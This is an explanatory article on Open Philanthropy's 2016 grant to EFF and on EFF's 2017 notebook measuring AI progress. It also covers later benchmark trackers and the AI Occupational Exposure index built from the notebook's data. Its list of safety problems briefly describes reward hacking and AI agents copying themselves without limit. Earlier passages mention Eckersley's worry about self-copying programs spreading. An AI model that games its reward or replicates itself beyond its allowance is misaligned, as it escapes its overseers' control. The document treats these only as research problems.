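# Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation for measuring AI progress

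## The grant and the reasons for it

In November 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a US grantmaker, awarded $199,000 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US nonprofit that defends civil liberties in digital technology. The grant paid for preliminary work on policy questions about progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Peter Eckersley, EFF's chief computer scientist, led the work. The grant's best-documented product is a public notebook from 2017 in which EFF collected test results from across AI research.

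Open Philanthropy's page on the grant, *Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2016), was published that December. It gives the grant's title as "Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts" and lists it under the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The text is two sentences long. One states the grant's purpose, and the other justifies it by saying that Eckersley's background, which included policy and advocacy work on technology, "makes him a good candidate to do this type of work".

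Open Philanthropy published no other reasons for the grant. It did not name the staff member who investigated the grant or say how long the money should last, what EFF had agreed to produce, or how anyone would judge the result. The page has no later update or evaluation. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy gave away in those years, has its own listing, *Electronic Frontier Foundation*, but it adds almost nothing beyond a one-line purpose, "To support work on artificial intelligence led by Peter Eckersley."

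Holden Karnofsky explained in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that a "recommended" grant was one that a grant investigator had proposed and that he and Cari Tuna, a co-founder of Good Ventures, had approved. Someone therefore did investigate the EFF grant, but the grant page does not include whatever that investigator wrote about EFF. Fuller reasons have to come from what Open Philanthropy published about AI that year and from its notes of earlier talks with Eckersley.

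### The grantmaker and the grantee

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, which Tuna had founded with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to GiveWell (2017), it became a separate organisation in June 2017, after it had made the award. On November 18, 2025, it changed its name to Coefficient Giving (2025).

The name Open Philanthropy, which dates from 2014, referred partly to the organisation's unusual openness. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organisation published notes from nearly every conversation its staff had with experts in its early years, but later stopped because the practice did not scale. Because of this practice, the written record covers what Eckersley told the funder in much more detail than the funder's reasons for making the grant.

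EFF has existed since 1990, and AI was a small part of its work in the mid-2010s. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that EFF had about 70 staff and worked on political campaigning, software, and "impact litigation", meaning lawsuits that aim to change the law, not just to win for one client. Litigation took the largest share of the budget. Eckersley ran the software side, which had grown from two people to about ten, counting contractors and part-timers. Its products included HTTPS Everywhere and Let's Encrypt, which spread encryption on the web, and Privacy Badger, a browser privacy tool.

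Eckersley was also a plausible person to put between engineers and policymakers. XPRIZE's *Peter Eckersley* lists a doctorate in computer science and law from the University of Melbourne, and USENIX's *Peter Eckersley* mentions his part in starting the campaign against SOPA and PIPA, two US bills that would have created blacklists of websites. In hindsight, one of his team's campaigns looks like a smaller version of the AI work. After Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance, EFF published scorecards of which email providers encrypted the mail they sent to each other. By Eckersley's account, the share that did so rose from about one third to two thirds within a year, and engineers at three or four of the 20 largest providers thanked EFF for helping them make the case internally. He had thus seen public measurements help change what companies did, though the scorecards' own effect is hard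 to know because other pressures, above all the leaks, were pushing providers the same way.

The grant was useful to EFF but did not greatly change its finances. Also in 2016, the MacArthur Foundation awarded EFF $900,000 over three years for general operations.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted from AI policy work

That spring, Open Philanthropy had decided to make AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky's May 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He defined this as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He worried mainly about misuse of such systems and accidents involving them. He considered job losses from automation a lower priority for grants because he expected them to come gradually and get attention from others.

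Part of the post comes close to describing the EFF project. Karnofsky wanted institutions with strong policy expertise to consider different scenarios for transformative AI and work out how governments, companies and researchers should react in each. He also wanted them to work with machine learning researchers to find signs that a particular scenario was becoming more likely. The institutions could start with nearer-term questions, such as the misuse of surveillance and drones, both of which EFF already worked on. The word "scenarios" in the grant's title fits this programme well, though Open Philanthropy did not make this connection on the grant page.

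Karnofsky also worried that if Open Philanthropy paid people to think and talk about misuse, they would have an incentive to attract attention to the subject, which could bring on regulation that he thought premature and possibly harmful. He still saw a case for credible public analysis of when governments should step in, even if the answer for the time being was that they should not. The EFF might have looked like a reasonable home for that work, since it had its own reputation and regularly explained technology to lawmakers. But it was also an advocacy group, where one would expect the incentive he described to be strongest. Open Philanthropy did not address this tension in anything it published about the grant.

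In his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey (2017), Open Philanthropy's program officer for the area, said the organisation was not sure how to build a field of AI strategy or where to find people with the right mix of skills. He called its activities in this area "pretty scattered and experimental", and said they included a few experimental grants to people in academia and elsewhere to see who would be productive. Dewey did not mention EFF, but a grant for "preliminary work", with one person's suitability as its only stated reason, looks very much like one of these experiments.

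Two other grants from 2016 put the size of EFF's in context. In June, Open Philanthropy funded Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, to study a future in which AI grows out of the steady accumulation of ordinary software and no single actor controls it. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University* lists $277,435 over three years, including $12,910 added in July 2017 to cover a rise in the cost of releasing Hanson from teaching. The original award was $264,525, or about $88,000 a year. EFF received three quarters of the original award, over an unpublished period. The other grant, dated December 2016 in Good Ventures' *AI Impacts*, gave $32,000 to AI Impacts, which researches the likely effects of human-level AI.

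The EFF and Hanson grants differ more in documentation than in money. For Hanson, Open Philanthropy explained why he suited the project and why he would probably not do it without the grant. It acknowledged that his scenario might turn out to have been foreseeably unlikely, and it listed questions to ask later, including whether his planned book was making progress. Hanson had an outline ready before the funder showed any interest, which made the case easier to write. Open Philanthropy (2016) wrote only two sentences about the AI Impacts grant, as it did for EFF's, so the short EFF page is not a sign of doubt about Eckersley. It does, however, give outsiders too little information to check the grant against its own goals, as they could with Hanson's.

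### The conversations before the award

Open Philanthropy published notes from three conversations with Eckersley in the 18 months before the grant. The notes are staff paraphrases of his main points, not transcripts.

Nick Beckstead, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, held the earliest of these conversations on May 27, 2015. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley* (2015), it began with EFF's existing work and then broadened. Eckersley thought that machine learning could make it easier for a surveillance agency to reconstruct a person's past. He said that EFF was seeking a court ruling to stop the US National Security Agency from using machine learning to choose which email accounts to request warrants for. He also discussed possible safeguards for armed drones and found flaws in most of them. A radio shutdown code, for instance, fails if somebody wraps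 part of the drone in aluminium foil. A rule that a human must approve each attack does little if the human approves everything. He suggested landmine treaties as a model for what regulating a tempting weapon could achieve.

The conversation then turned to matters that Eckersley considered very speculative, such as computer emulations of human brains. One of his worries was that if emulations can copy themselves, evolutionary selection may leave the ones that copy themselves most owning everything, even without violence. He also noted that most AI development happened privately inside large companies, which could concentrate power in a few hands. He thought more open development might reduce that risk, but that one would have to weigh it against the downsides.

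On August 4, 2015, Luke Muehlhauser, another research analyst, came with a narrower question. He wanted to know whether there was computer security research that looked unimportant now, would matter once AI was far more advanced, and might need decades of work. Eckersley had several candidates, which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley* (2015) sets out:

- AI components inside security systems might be open to a machine version of "social engineering", the trick of getting past a defence by exploiting how people think.
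- AI that kept a power grid stable would itself become a point of failure. This concerned him more than the stock market, where crude automated trading and hostile behaviour already had a long history.
- Computers might need rebuilding from the hardware up, because current chips leak information through their timing, power use and radio emissions.

He also asked whether engineers can find general testing methods that give them confidence in a complex AI system. If so, they might deploy new systems after months of study, rather than the years it could take to examine each one from scratch.

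The conversation closest to the grant took place on May 26, 2016, three weeks after Karnofsky's post. Karnofsky and Helen Toner, a research analyst, spoke with Eckersley and Jeremy Gillula, a staff technologist at EFF. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016) describes the conversation as part of an early investigation into how the funder could support AI policy and strategy.

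Much of it concerned the theft of AI programs. The two technologists thought that how easily a program could be copied depended most on how freely it communicated with the internet. With open communication, protection might be impossible. Restricting what could pass in and out would help slightly, and cutting the connection would help more, but even then the most resourceful attackers would be hard to stop. They estimated that an AI company would need about ten years to build adequate defences against expert thieves. Gillula expected perhaps one or two years' notice of important technical developments. On these estimates, a company that waited for clear signs before building its defences would start far too late.

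They were pessimistic about preventing an arms race, mainly because nobody could predict what form it would take or which kinds of AI it would involve, and preparing for the wrong scenario could waste effort. For governance, they suggested a "constitution"-like agreement setting out the rights and responsibilities of everyone concerned, including the AIs themselves, and they thought EFF had relevant expertise for drafting one.

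In 2015 Eckersley had presented open development as a possible check on corporate power. In 2016 he instead emphasised that developers should share AI programs openly only with some assurance that the programs would not come under strong evolutionary pressure, because otherwise an aggressive one might spread and dominate. Gillula added that programs that could run only on proprietary hardware might be safer to share. OpenAI, then a new research organisation, had asked Eckersley to help it think about the same question.

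A passage near the end most plainly anticipates the grant, through which Open Philanthropy was funding Eckersley's work at EFF six months later. At the time, EFF considered AI safety "an experimental area" but was open to exploring certain issues on a contractual basis. If Eckersley wrote a research paper on the subject, he might do so through EFF or another institution, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

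None of the three sets of notes contains a proposal to measure AI progress. The closest is Gillula's remark in 2016 that progress would probably come through a gradual stream of software releases, in which significant moments might be hard to detect. A running record of results could help with that problem and would also suit Karnofsky's wish for early signs. But neither man suggested such a record in the notes, and the idea may well have come after the award. An acknowledgement in the notebook, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, does connect it to the grant. In it, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) credited Open Philanthropy with supporting EFF's work on the project and thanked Toner, among many others, for conversations and suggestions.

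### Benchmarks and the missing overview

AI researchers measure progress mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed test, usually a dataset with a scoring rule, that anyone can use to compare AI systems. In image recognition, for example, the organisers assemble photographs with known labels, each team runs its system on them, and the score is the share of photographs the system labels incorrectly. Because the task and the scoring rule stay the same, results from different years can be compared.

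ImageNet, an image recognition contest, was the best-known example in 2016. In the results that Eckersley and Nasser compiled, the error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, then to 16.4% in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet entered. By 2016 it was 3.0%. News coverage of any one system would not have shown both the abrupt improvement in 2012 and the steady gains that followed.

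But it shows this for only one task. Each branch of AI had its own tests and units. Researchers scored language models in bits per character, a measure of how well a system predicts the next piece of text, and translation systems in BLEU, an automatic comparison with professional human translations. New results appeared in separate research papers, and most people who collected them covered a single field. Rodrigo Benenson collected results for computer vision and Gabriel Synnaeve for speech recognition, and the Swedish Computer Chess Association had a history of chess programs.

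When it launched the notebook, EFF wrote that there was no "good single place" to look up the best results on clearly defined machine learning tests. EFF had an interest in saying this because it was launching a tracker, and the claim needs a little qualification because others had already done related work. Katja Grace had compared algorithmic progress in six domains, Sarah Constantin had written about performance trends across AI, and Jack Clark and Miles Brundage had collected measurements of progress. EFF drew on all of these. Still, people outside EFF saw a similar gap. Yoav Shoham, the Stanford computer scientist who conceived the AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field, said in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* that "we are flying blind in our discussions about artificial intelligence" for lack of data. In 2016, a policy analyst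 who wanted to know which abilities were improving quickly and which had hardly improved would have had to piece the answer together from specialists' web pages and the papers themselves.

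## How the notebook measured AI progress

Eckersley and his EFF colleague Yomna Nasser created the notebook with Open Philanthropy's support, and EFF launched it in June 2017 to inform policy. At the launch, EFF wrote that it wanted to know which types of AI it needed to "start engaging with on legal, political, and technical safety fronts". It also wanted journalists and policymakers to anticipate risks rather than catch up with them later. In *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, Eckersley called the work a pilot and asked how much of the talk about AI was hype and how much was real progress.

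### From research papers to graphs

The project was a Jupyter Notebook, a web document that mixes text with working code. Eckersley and Nasser arranged its contents in levels. The top level consisted of problems, which were important categories of task that a system might learn, such as understanding images. A problem could have subproblems, which were simpler cases of it or steps towards solving it. Problems and subproblems could have metrics, usually test datasets, and each metric could have measurements. A measurement was one system's score on one metric at one time, so a single paper often supplied several.

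Ideally, a metric specified both the task software should learn and the training data it would get. Facebook's bAbi test, a set of simple reading and reasoning questions, shows why the training data matters. With 10,000 training examples for each type of question, the best system answered 99.7% correctly, and the notebook lists that metric as solved. With 1,000 examples, the best score was 93.6%, and the notebook lists that metric as unsolved.

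Problems also had tags. Some named a subject, such as "vision" or "safety", and others compared the task with human ability:

- "agi", for artificial general intelligence, meant that the majority of capable humans could do it, so a general AI could too.
- "super" meant that only the very best humans, or human organisations, could do it.
- "verysuper" meant that neither humans nor their organisations could do it yet.

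Eckersley and Nasser tagged 27 problems "agi", two "super" and none "verysuper". These tags were judgement calls. For example, they did not apply "agi" to the problem of avoiding "reward hacking", where a system collects its reward without doing what its designers intended. They reasoned that humans are only partly resistant to it themselves, as addiction seems to show.

Much of the data came from specialists' collections, including a survey of visual question answering by Qi Wu and colleagues and Eric Yuan's comparison of reading comprehension datasets. One program copied results from Rodrigo Benenson's computer vision site, which the authors edited by hand. Another processed a table of Atari video game scores pasted in from a paper. The authors typed in many of the remaining results. They prioritized scores at or near the best of their time, but also accepted others that gave a sense of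 the field.

AI researchers often post a paper online and then revise it, so using the date of a revision could make a result look newer than it was. If several versions had the same score, the notebook used the date of the earliest. If a later version improved on the score, contributors could enter the original result alone or list each version separately.

The code turned these entries into tables and graphs and labelled each metric "SOLVED", "not solved" or "?". It also exported everything as JSON, a format other programs can read. The project's files were on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone could propose a change. In a later version, Eckersley and Nasser put an edit link beside every table.

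Outsiders contributed to the notebook, including staff at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who used GitHub to submit scores for Aristo, their system for answering school science questions. Aristo scored 61.3% on elementary-school questions without diagrams and 34.3% on middle-school questions with them. A later version of the notebook also changed the score for DCN+, a reading comprehension system. An earlier copy had given DCN+ and another system, RMR, identical scores on both measures of the same test, which looks like a copying mistake.

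### The ImageNet series

ImageNet is the easiest example to follow because it had one contest a year. The notebook stored errors as fractions, from 0.28191 in 2010 to 0.02251 in 2017. The table shows them as percentages and adds the proportional fall from the year before.

| Year | System | Error | Fall from previous year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC UIUC | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 9% |
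| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 28% |
| 2014 | VGG | 7.4% | 37% |
| 2015 | MSRA | 3.6% | 52% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 16% |
| 2017 | SE-ResNet152 / WMW | 2.3% | 25% |

Over seven years, the error fell by a factor of about 12.5, halving on average roughly every 23 months. The largest drop in percentage points came in 2012, when AlexNet cut the error by more than nine points, but the largest proportional drop came in 2015, when the error more than halved. By 2017, the annual improvement was less than one percentage point.

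The notebook's table has another row, from April 2015, with an error of 4.58%. It lists the paper *Deep Image* as the source and "withdrawn" as the system's name. Keeping the row preserved the history, but anyone who used the data without reading the labels could mistake the withdrawn score for a valid one.

Eckersley and Nasser marked ImageNet as solved, but they had not marked any of the notebook's 12 metrics for image comprehension as solved. Image comprehension included answering questions about what was happening in a picture.

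### What the totals were made of

A preserved 2017 copy of the notebook contains 57 problems, 129 metrics and 1,636 measurements. Eckersley and Nasser had marked 61 of the metrics, or 47%, as solved. This doesn't mean that AI was nearly halfway through a broad list of tasks.

Of the 61 solved metrics, 46 were Atari 2600 games. The notebook counted each game as a separate metric, so one problem, "Simple video games", had 58 metrics. Systems had solved 79% of the Atari metrics but only 21% of the rest (15 of 71). Because researchers had tested their systems on dozens of Atari games, the overall share of solved metrics was much higher than it would have been if Atari had counted once.

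Of the other 15, five were speech recognition tests, four were image recognition tests, and three were chess, Go and the larger bAbi test. The last three concerned fairness and privacy and had no scores. The authors marked each of these three as solved and linked to a paper describing a method, such as federated learning, which trains a shared system from updates made on users' own data. They counted the same in the total as results on tests, although a published method is weaker evidence.

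Of the notebook's 57 problems, 34 had no metric. According to the notebook, a suitable test might exist but not have been added, or the published literature might have none. The empty entries were partly deliberate, because EFF wanted researchers to use the notebook to find problems that needed new tests.

Safety was the area with the least data. Eleven problems had the "safety" tag, but only one, detecting pedestrians and other obstacles for self-driving cars, had any metrics. That problem had five datasets and no results. According to a comment in the code, pedestrian detectors that miss fewer pedestrians raise more false alarms, and the authors had not yet decided how to put that tradeoff on a scale.

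The safety problems without any metric included:

- avoiding reward hacking
- avoiding harmful side effects that nobody thought to rule out when setting the goal
- scalable supervision, which the authors described as essentially teaching systems ethics and morality
- safe exploration, or learning that an action is catastrophic without trying it
- preventing an AI agent from copying itself without limit

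The last item resembles the worry about self-copying programs that Eckersley had raised with Open Philanthropy before the grant. Because tests were missing, the notebook could show policymakers which safety problems he and Nasser thought important, but not whether anyone was making progress on them. This was a serious limitation, since "technical safety" was one of EFF's stated reasons for the project. But it mostly reflected the state of the research, and a small team at EFF could hardly have invented all the missing tests. Eckersley remained interested in such tests, and *Tagged “ai”*, a page on his personal site pde.is, later listed a post introducing SafeLife, a set of safety benchmarks for systems that learn by trial and error.

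### Errors and limits

Some of the notebook's faults were minor. Its authors said they had not carefully checked the dates of roughly the first 100 measurements, about 6% of the total, against earlier versions of the papers. Any date errors would matter to somebody timing a particular advance, but probably not to somebody looking at a trend over several years.

Duplicates also affected the counts. The Atari list had both "Pit Fall" and "Pitfall!", neither solved. The authors entered the problem of writing software from specifications twice, under slightly different names, and a misspelt tag, "languge", became a separate category. The program that copied Benenson's data also left out more than 30 object-detection scores, which it listed as "not yet imported".

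Human performance was a more fundamental difficulty. Eckersley and Nasser called it "a very arbitrary standard, but one we're familiar with", and for some tasks nobody knew exactly how well humans performed. For predicting English text, they cited Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that humans manage between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, where lower is better. A program that scored 1.3 would match humans by the upper figure but fall well short by the lower one. The Hutter Prize, a text compression test in the same units, is marked "not solved" in one preserved copy of the notebook and "SOLVED" in a later one.

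A pass mark also loses information. Once an Atari system beat the human score, its metric counted as solved, whether the system's score was slightly higher or ten times as high. The tables still listed the scores, but the systems were tested under different conditions. Some began each game after a random number of idle moves, and others from positions that expert human players had reached.

The authors warned that scores in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, were not stable because the questions had to change every year. They suggested also giving each year's questions to the best entrants from earlier years, which would have made the results easier to compare. For translation, they used automatic scores because human evaluation was expensive and hard to replicate, but they noted that human judgement ultimately decides whether a translation is accurate.

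The notebook did not record how much computing power, time or money a system needed, so two systems with the same score looked equal even if one had cost a thousand times more to train. In the project's published answers to questions, Eckersley and Nasser said they would "love to" track the speed and efficiency of training and invited volunteers to organise the data. When asked why a given dataset was missing, they replied that their team was very small and the task was large. They also said the project was not meant to predict when artificial general intelligence would arrive.

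These are fair replies for a pilot. They also show how much the project depended on volunteers. Its authors hoped that a coalition of organisations would eventually support it, but that did not happen. One copy of the notebook includes a result from 20 September 2017, and the suggested citation had an open-ended date, "(2017-)". Eckersley and Nasser's page now has "Archived" in its title and a notice that nobody has updated the project since 2017, but EFF gives no reason there.

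### Measuring progress in 2025 and 2026

Tests now become outdated much faster. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects published in 2020. The best language model at the time scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and scores then levelled off near 93%, the practical ceiling, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, came out in early 2025. The best score on it rose from 13.4% at release to 44.7% by April 2026.

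People who track AI progress have responded partly by combining tests. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's overall index value to its expected score on that benchmark. A steep curve suggests that models will soon reach the top of the test, while a shallower one can separate models over a wider range of ability. The index can therefore compare a new model with a much older one even after the tests the older model took have become too easy. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best index score accelerated by 90% in April 2024.

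The notebook's data could not have supported an index of this kind across AI as a whole, because most of its systems could do only one type of task. A speech recogniser, for example, could not play Pong. Eckersley and Nasser included a metric for breadth, which required a single system to solve every other solved problem in the notebook, but it had no results. Today's general-purpose models can take tests in many subjects, which gives Epoch AI the overlapping scores it needs. However, an index value has no plain meaning until one converts it back into scores on particular tests.

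METR, a California group that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to understand. It records how long skilled professionals take to complete tasks, mostly in software. It runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how their success rate falls as the human time increases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI can work alone. Eckersley and Nasser also compared machines with people, but they often used a single pass mark, while METR uses human time as a continuous scale.

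Lee reported that METR estimated the horizon at four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had just increased the number of tasks estimated to take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

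Independent analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

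In November 2026, METR released new results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

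Longer tasks also make measurement expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Eckersley and Nasser, by contrast, collected more than 1,600 scores that other people had already published.

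## What others built from the data

Other collections soon added the notebook's scores. Stanford's AI Index listed EFF as a data provider in its first report, in 2017. Papers with Code, a free site that collected machine learning software and results, imported EFF's data along with data from other trackers, as Georgieff and Hyee noted in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2022). The site kept tracking new results long after EFF had stopped, but its owner, Meta, shut it down in July 2025.

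The most ambitious use of the data came from Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, both then at New York University's business school. Earlier estimates of how many jobs machines could take over differed widely. Frey and Osborne had put 47% of US employment at high risk, while a report for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the figure at 9%. Felten, Raj and Seamans wanted to trace measured progress in AI to the occupations it might affect, for better or worse, rather than predict which jobs would disappear.

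### The December 2017 draft

In *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries* (2017), Felten, Raj and Seamans took 16 categories from the notebook. Within each category, they rescaled the metrics, calculated progress on each with a logarithmic function of its error rate, and combined the results into a single slope.

On a logarithmic scale, equal proportional improvements count equally, so cutting an error rate from 20% to 10% counts as much as cutting it from 4% to 2%. In the notebook's ImageNet series, the natural logarithm of the error fell from −1.27 in 2010 to −3.79 in 2017. That is an average slope of 0.36 a year, which corresponds to the error falling by about 30% annually. The draft does not contain this calculation. It gives a slope of 0.2300 for image recognition, but the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the draft's figure combines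 eight metrics and the draft does not give the rescaling formula or the base of the logarithm.

| Category | Slope in the 2017 draft |
| --- | --- |
| Real-time video games | 0.2710 |
| Image recognition | 0.2300 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.1890 |
| Visual question answering | 0.1490 |
| Generating images | 0.0925 |
| Speech recognition | 0.0810 |
| Abstract strategy games | 0.0180 |
| Language modelling | 0.0127 |
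| Translation | 0.0091 |
| Seven other categories | 0 |

Taken literally, the figures mean that AI had improved 21 times as fast at video games as at language modelling, and 30 times as fast as at translation. These ratios depend heavily on the units. A game score can keep rising, but the number of bits a model needs per character of English cannot fall below a certain level, because text is partly unpredictable. A small drop in that number can mean a large gain in what a model can do.

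The seven zeros are a bigger problem. They covered conversation, writing computer programs from specifications, video recognition, automated hacking, pedestrian detection and two kinds of technical problem-solving. Felten and colleagues used zero wherever EFF had little or no information on past progress, so a gap in the notebook counted as no progress in AI. Georgieff and Hyee later lost this distinction, describing the seven as applications in which AI had made no progress over the period.

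Felten and colleagues next linked the categories to human abilities. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, describes each job in terms of 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. The researchers built a matrix showing how relevant each AI category was to each ability, using their own best estimates and input from several computer science PhD students. They called the matrix "rudimentary" and planned to survey experts for a better one. For each occupation, they then multiplied the effect on each ability by that ability's importance and prevalence in the job, and added up the results. The total has no natural unit and is useful only for comparing occupations.

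Airline pilots ranked as the most affected occupation, followed by physicists, surgeons, commercial pilots and air traffic controllers. Models ranked as the least affected, followed by telemarketers.

Felten and colleagues checked the scores against the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' official definitions of occupations, which the bureau had last updated in 2010 and planned to change in part in 2018. If AI had altered an occupation, its definition should have been more likely to need changing. The correlation between the scores and the planned changes was 0.0735 (p = 0.0412), which they considered a confirmation. It is a very weak one. Squaring the correlation shows that the scores accounted for about half of one percent of the variation in which definitions changed. The p-value is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and definitions change for many reasons besides AI. Three of the ten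 most affected occupations had a planned change, compared with none of the ten least affected, but two of those three were types of pilot.

The draft also reported a correlation of −0.1682 with wages and no significant correlation with employment, in a test covering 2010 to 2016. It rightly cautioned against reading too much into these results. *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2019) used a revised measure and found a small positive change in wages in affected occupations, mainly those needing more software skills, and again no change in employment.

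The published version, *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018), kept the basic method and the check against job definitions. It covered progress from 2010 to 2015, while the draft had gone up to 2016. The published abstract doesn't mention wages or industries. The replication record lists O*NET and EFF's project as the data sources.

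### The AI Occupational Exposure index

Felten, Raj and Seamans dropped the slopes in 2021, when *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* introduced the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE). The index was meant to look forward rather than measure the effect of past progress. It gave equal weight to ten of EFF's applications: the nine with a slope above zero in the 2017 draft, plus the recognition of instrumental music tracks.

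This greatly reduced the role of EFF's numbers. In 2017 they had determined how much each category counted. In 2021 EFF's records helped the researchers choose and define the applications, but the speed of progress in each no longer affected the result.

Gig workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, now supplied the matrix. Georgieff and Hyee, describing the survey in the earlier papers, report that 200 workers per application said whether it could be used for a given ability. The share who said yes became the score, between 0 and 1. Adding up an ability's ten scores gives its exposure, A. The index for an occupation k is then a weighted average of A over the 52 abilities j:

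AIOEₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

L is the ability's prevalence in the occupation and I its importance, each divided by the maximum on O*NET's scale. An invented occupation with only two abilities shows how this works:

| Ability | A | L | I | L × I | A × L × I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oral comprehension | 6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 4.32 |
| Static strength | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
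| Total | | | | 0.80 | 4.48 |

The index is 4.48 ÷ 0.80, or 5.6. If the job demanded as much strength as comprehension, the total in the last column would rise to 5.76, but the index would fall to 5.76 ÷ 1.44, or 4.0. The 2017 method used only the total, so it would have rated this second job as more affected. The 2021 method rates it as less exposed, because a larger share of the work depends on strength, where AI is less useful.

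Before this division, surgeons had the third-highest score and physicists the fourth. Afterwards, physicists ranked 61st of 774 occupations. Surgeons fell to 387th, just below average, because surgery also draws on many physical and sensory abilities. Finally, Felten and colleagues rescaled the index to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a negative score means below-average exposure.

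Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries scored highest on the index, and dancers scored lowest. The researchers reported that the matrix stayed consistent when they used only respondents with graduate degrees, or only those with degrees in computer science or engineering. The index also changed little when they left out some of the applications, and employers advertising jobs in higher-scoring occupations asked for more AI skills.

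Because the scores are free and easy to attach to other data, many researchers have used them. The index's creators also made versions for industries and for US counties. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) adapted the index to 108 countries with about 89% of the world's employment, and the Federal Reserve's *Educational Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence, Accessible Data* (2025) applied variants of it to college majors. As recently as October 2026, *Practice Makes Perfect* used the AIOE as its main measure, comparing workers in the most and least exposed quarters of occupations before and after ChatGPT.

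In March 2023, Felten, Raj and Seamans responded to ChatGPT with a new version of their scores. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* set the weight of every application except language modelling to zero and left the rest of the calculation unchanged. The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the original ones.

Dropping nine of the ten applications, including image recognition and both kinds of game, left the overall pattern of the AIOE almost unchanged. This can be seen as a sign that the index is robust, but it also means that the index barely distinguishes one kind of AI from another. The likely reason is that all ten applications were most closely linked to cognitive and sensory abilities, as the 2021 article reports. The index therefore largely separates desk work from physical work.

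### Why telemarketers went from the bottom to the top

The 2017 draft ranked telemarketers second among the least affected occupations. The 2023 version ranked them as the most affected, with a score of 1.926, ahead of university teachers of English literature. Felten and colleagues suggested that a language model could give a telemarketer prompts during a call, or that a bot could make the call instead.

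The first list covers past progress across AI and the second covers language modelling alone, but that difference doesn't seem enough to explain a complete reversal. At least three changes in method could also have contributed.

One reason telemarketers scored low in 2017 is the weighting of the different kinds of AI. Video games and image recognition made up 48% of the sum of the slopes that year, and language modelling about 1%. The draft also simulated an advance in one category at a time. Telemarketers were the least affected of all occupations when only games or only image recognition advanced, but they were not among the ten least affected when only speech recognition did.

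Another is the division by the breadth of abilities. Telemarketing depends on little besides talking and listening, so a method that added up effects over all 52 abilities was bound to give it a low total. Locker room attendants show the same shift. They were third on the 2017 list of least affected occupations but scored 0.279 in 2023, above the average, although language is not central to their work.

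The matrix also switched from estimates by students and the authors to estimates by gig workers, who may have seen the links between AI and human abilities differently.

The division probably mattered most. Once it was in place, giving all the weight to language modelling changed the scores little overall (the correlation was 0.979). Single occupations can still move a long way despite such a high correlation. Actuaries, for example, fell from 3rd to 132nd. Recalculating the 2017 scores with one change at a time would show which change mattered most.

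### Criticisms of the index

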